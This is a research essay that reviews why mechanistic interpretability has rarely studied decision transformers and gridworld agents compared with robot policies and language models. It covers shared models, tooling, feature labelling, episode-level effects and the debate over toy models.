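In early 2023, Neel Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems, that he hadn't seen much work on reverse-engineering agents. He named two main papers that had tried, but neither studied a transformer trained on recorded trajectories.

Surveys still centre on language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover transformers in general, but write that researchers developed the methods mainly on models that generate text. The table of contents has no heading for reinforcement-learning agents or robot policies, though a closing part on other kinds of model covers convolutional, state-space and diffusion networks. Decision transformers are transformers but not language models, so they fall between these categories. *Mechanistic Interpretability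 for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) discusses reinforcement learning as a way to fine-tune language models on human preferences. That survey covers only language models by design, so its omission of reinforcement-learning agents is less significant.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 gave these results:

| Search terms | Papers from | Top results | What they included |
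|---|---|---|---|
| mechanistic interpretability of decision transformers | any year | 8 | no mechanistic study of a decision transformer |
| Decision Transformer attention heads circuit analysis return-to-go internal representations interpretability | 2025 on | 7 | no circuit study |
| survey of interpretability for vision-language-action models: mechanistic analysis of robot policies | 2026 on | 5 | all five on interpreting such models |

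These results are best matches, so they don't include every relevant paper. Neither decision-transformer search found Zhao and colleagues' work on Markov heads, and Joseph published his studies on forums that arXiv doesn't cover. The closest match, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), averages attention scores over 1,000 steps to suggest why a variant with less redundant input performs better, but it contains no circuit analysis.

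Robot policies have received more interpretability work. At least eleven papers from 2026 read or edit the activations of vision-language-action models, including *Not All Features Are Created Equal* in March and *Present but Not Remembered* (2026), on how these policies encode earlier images, in July. In September 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon et al., 2025) had found "relatively little work" on robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) still counted only a handful of studies in October 2026, although *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) had already cited six in May.

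The shortage of interpretability work is therefore clearest for models conditioned on a return label, such as decision transformers, and it is shrinking fast for robot policies. A good explanation should apply more to decision transformers than to robot policies, but several of the usual ones fit robot policies better.

### Models, pipelines and tools

Most studies of robot policies use the same few public models, especially OpenVLA and π0.5, so one team can check another's method on the same policy, as Zhou and colleagues did with COAST. Studies of decision transformers have no such shared model. Researchers usually train a new one for each study, so their findings concern different networks and don't build on each other.

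Even public models can receive little attention. The Minecraft agent VPT is public, and *Mining the Diamond Miner* applied circuit analysis to it in 2023, but only a few studies have followed. Joseph also released MemoryDT and its code, but apparently no one else has analysed its circuits.

Preparing a model for analysis also takes a lot of time. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Joseph reports spending four months on a pipeline for training decision transformers in gridworlds. He lost some of that time trying to generate recordings with a transformer trained by online reinforcement learning, before he switched to BabyAI's recurrent network. Someone studying a language model, by contrast, can download one and start the same day. Joseph expected others to be able to reuse his pipeline, which should save later researchers some of this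 work.

Joseph's library includes a script that trains a PPO agent and records its trajectories, a decision transformer with its own training script, and the app he used to study both his models. *CircRL* is a smaller library for reinforcement-learning policies. It can cache and patch activations in PyTorch models, train linear probes, and collect episodes through a single interface. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, works immediately with GPT-style language models, but Nanda warned that adapting it to other architectures takes some effort.

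These tools cover the basic methods. A standard model that several groups analyse would probably help more than another library. Barez and colleagues list toy models with known mechanisms among the benchmarks that interpretability as a whole still needs, and a small gridworld policy could become one such model.

### Features without words

Researchers can often name a language model's features automatically. They can project a feature's direction into the vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely, or give another language model the passages that activate the feature most and ask for a description. Jin and colleagues point out that neither approach transfers easily to a robot policy, because its outputs are movements.

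Their substitute starts from the robot's motion. For each recorded episode, a program finds the fewest moments at which the gripper's positions, joined by straight lines, stay close to its real path. These moments tend to fall where the motion changes, such as at a grasp or a release. The program groups similar moments using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. It then scores every sparse-autoencoder feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls around each group. A vision-language model can describe the groups in words, but the scores don't depend on those descriptions. The method misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

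Labelling is an obstacle for robot policies, yet work on them is growing anyway. It is barely an obstacle in a gridworld like MemoryDT's, where every input already has a name, such as "key at (2,6)", so the absence of words in the data can't explain why so few people study small decision transformers.

### Behaviour that unfolds over an episode

An edit to an agent can look harmless at one step but make the whole episode fail. Jin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that reproduced 99.9% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations at layer 16. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones, the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. The same kind of replacement left π0.5's success rate above 95% at every layer they tried.

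They attribute the difference to how the two policies produce actions. OpenVLA picks each of an action's seven numbers from 256 bins, so a small error can change the bin, and such errors build up over an episode. Failed runs usually ended with the robot standing still. An action near zero leaves the camera image almost unchanged, and the model then outputs another action near zero.

Only running whole episodes can show how an input affects the final result, and this takes time. Jin and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task just to collect activations, then ten more per task for each layer they checked. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that even studies that edit activations leave out how an input's contribution carries through later states to the final result.

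Agents built on language models have the same problem. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist on a web page. To create matched pairs of runs for activation patching, they took the valid action the agent had chosen and removed it from the list of options. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs stopped being comparable after a single step. Aghzal and colleagues describe mechanistic work on such agents as limited too, so some of the shortage may come from studying actions rather than models without text.

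Gridworlds mostly avoid this difficulty because episodes are short and a researcher can change one object while keeping everything else the same. Joseph even considers episodes an advantage. A task such as fetching a key succeeds only if the model's actions are consistent across many forward passes, and he expected that consistency to be far easier to study in a gridworld than in a chatbot asked to start a business.

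### Easy tasks and difficult training

Nanda warned against tasks that a model can solve by memorising a fixed series of steps, because there may be nothing interesting to find. His warning applies to much of the decision-transformer literature. On the standard walking and running benchmarks, a network with no memory often does about as well as a decision transformer, so attention explains little of the performance. Under the diversity hypothesis, a network trained in an environment that hardly varies is also less likely to form features that people would recognise.

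Jin and colleagues cite evidence that robot policies, too, can complete their tasks without any general understanding of them. They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect a policy to have clean features just because it succeeds.

An easy task can also help because the correct algorithm is known, which is partly why Bloom and Bailey chose the corridor. The correct turn always depends on both the instruction and the targets, so a researcher knows what to look for.

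Simple tasks have attracted plenty of attention elsewhere in interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which generalise adding hours on a clock. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023 to explain how these networks work, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. MemoryDT has had no similar series of rival explanations, although its task is about as easy to state.

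Reinforcement learning also has a reputation for being hard to interpret. Nanda expected it to be harder to interpret than other deep learning and thought it might be a bad first project for newcomers. He was particularly worried about training, because whether an action is good depends on what the agent will do later, which changes as the agent learns. This objection doesn't apply to a model trained on a fixed set of recordings.

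Nanda suggested training a second network to copy an agent's action scores and analysing the copy. He guessed that reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs", circuits that were useful early in training but no longer matter, and that a copy would lack them. A transformer trained by behaviour cloning is close to such a copy, although it usually learns from the chosen actions rather than the scores. If he is right, offline models may be easier to interpret than the agents they imitate. Joseph planned to compare MemoryDT with its recurrent teacher but doesn't seem to have published the comparison.

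### The argument over toy models

When Bloom and Bailey published their study of MemoryDT, the commenter Charlie Steiner wrote that he wasn't sure it interested him for alignment, "since it's such a toy model". Bloom replied that its relevance depends on whether small models follow the same rules as large ones, whether studying them helps to find those rules, and whether the rules are worth knowing. He thought MemoryDT was more relevant than most toy models because of its size and because its architecture and training resemble those of a language model.

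Steiner also asked what would change in a larger model. Joseph expected the method to stay mostly the same, but he thought the circuits would be more complicated and the researcher would know much less about the training set. Steiner guessed that editing features directly would work the same way. Joseph was less confident, because features may overlap or occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. He saw this as a reason to understand a few simple models very well before moving to larger ones.

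In their post, Bloom and Bailey argue for studying goals and steering in small models. They note that earlier work had studied problems such as goal misgeneralisation without looking inside the network, or in networks that weren't transformers. A decision transformer is small enough to analyse, and its requested return works much like an instruction or a prompted goal, so a researcher can change the request, edit the representation and watch the resulting behaviour in one model. Joseph had earlier acknowledged that such models might not help with language models at all, but thought the idea was worth testing.

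There is still little evidence that findings from these models transfer to language models. Bloom and Bailey found opposite pairs of features like those in other small networks, and their decoys resemble steering by adding vectors. But nobody seems to have derived a prediction from MemoryDT and tested it in a language model. Findings can fail to transfer even between robot policies. When Jin and colleagues edited single features, OpenVLA's success rate fell measurably, but edits to π0.5's backbone had little effect. Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching, closely matched real patching in the robot policy GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

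Methods seem to transfer across models better than findings do. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques to state-space models, with varying success. A gridworld model may therefore be more useful for testing a method than for learning about language models, since the researcher can check the method's answer in a gridworld.

Joseph's reply to Steiner also suggests why interest in such models might fade. He called finding features in language models with sparse autoencoders "highly tractable", and if researchers can study the language model directly, they have less need of a stand-in. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and Joseph moved on to that work. This explanation fits the uneven pattern of research better than the others. People want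 to understand robot policies because they intend to use them, but they study a decision transformer in a gridworld mainly for what it might reveal about other systems.

### Reinforcement learning inside language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, so researchers interested in reinforcement learning can study it there too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) describes earlier research on explaining reinforcement learning as mainly about "lightweight" agents, and studies language models because their training had received too little attention. But that earlier research mostly used methods such as mapping influential input features and building simpler models that imitate the agent, rather than analyzing circuits.

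The newer topic has grown quickly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) already surveys this work and proposes using findings about a model's internals to improve the training algorithm, for example by basing part of the reward on attention patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to investigate the question in its title.

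This growth doesn't show that anyone left decision transformers for reasoning models, and no survey of researchers' choices seems to exist. It also can't have been the original cause, because Nanda found little work on agents in early 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It could still help explain why so few people took up the gridworld models afterwards, since a researcher who wants to know how reward affects a transformer no longer has to build an environment first.
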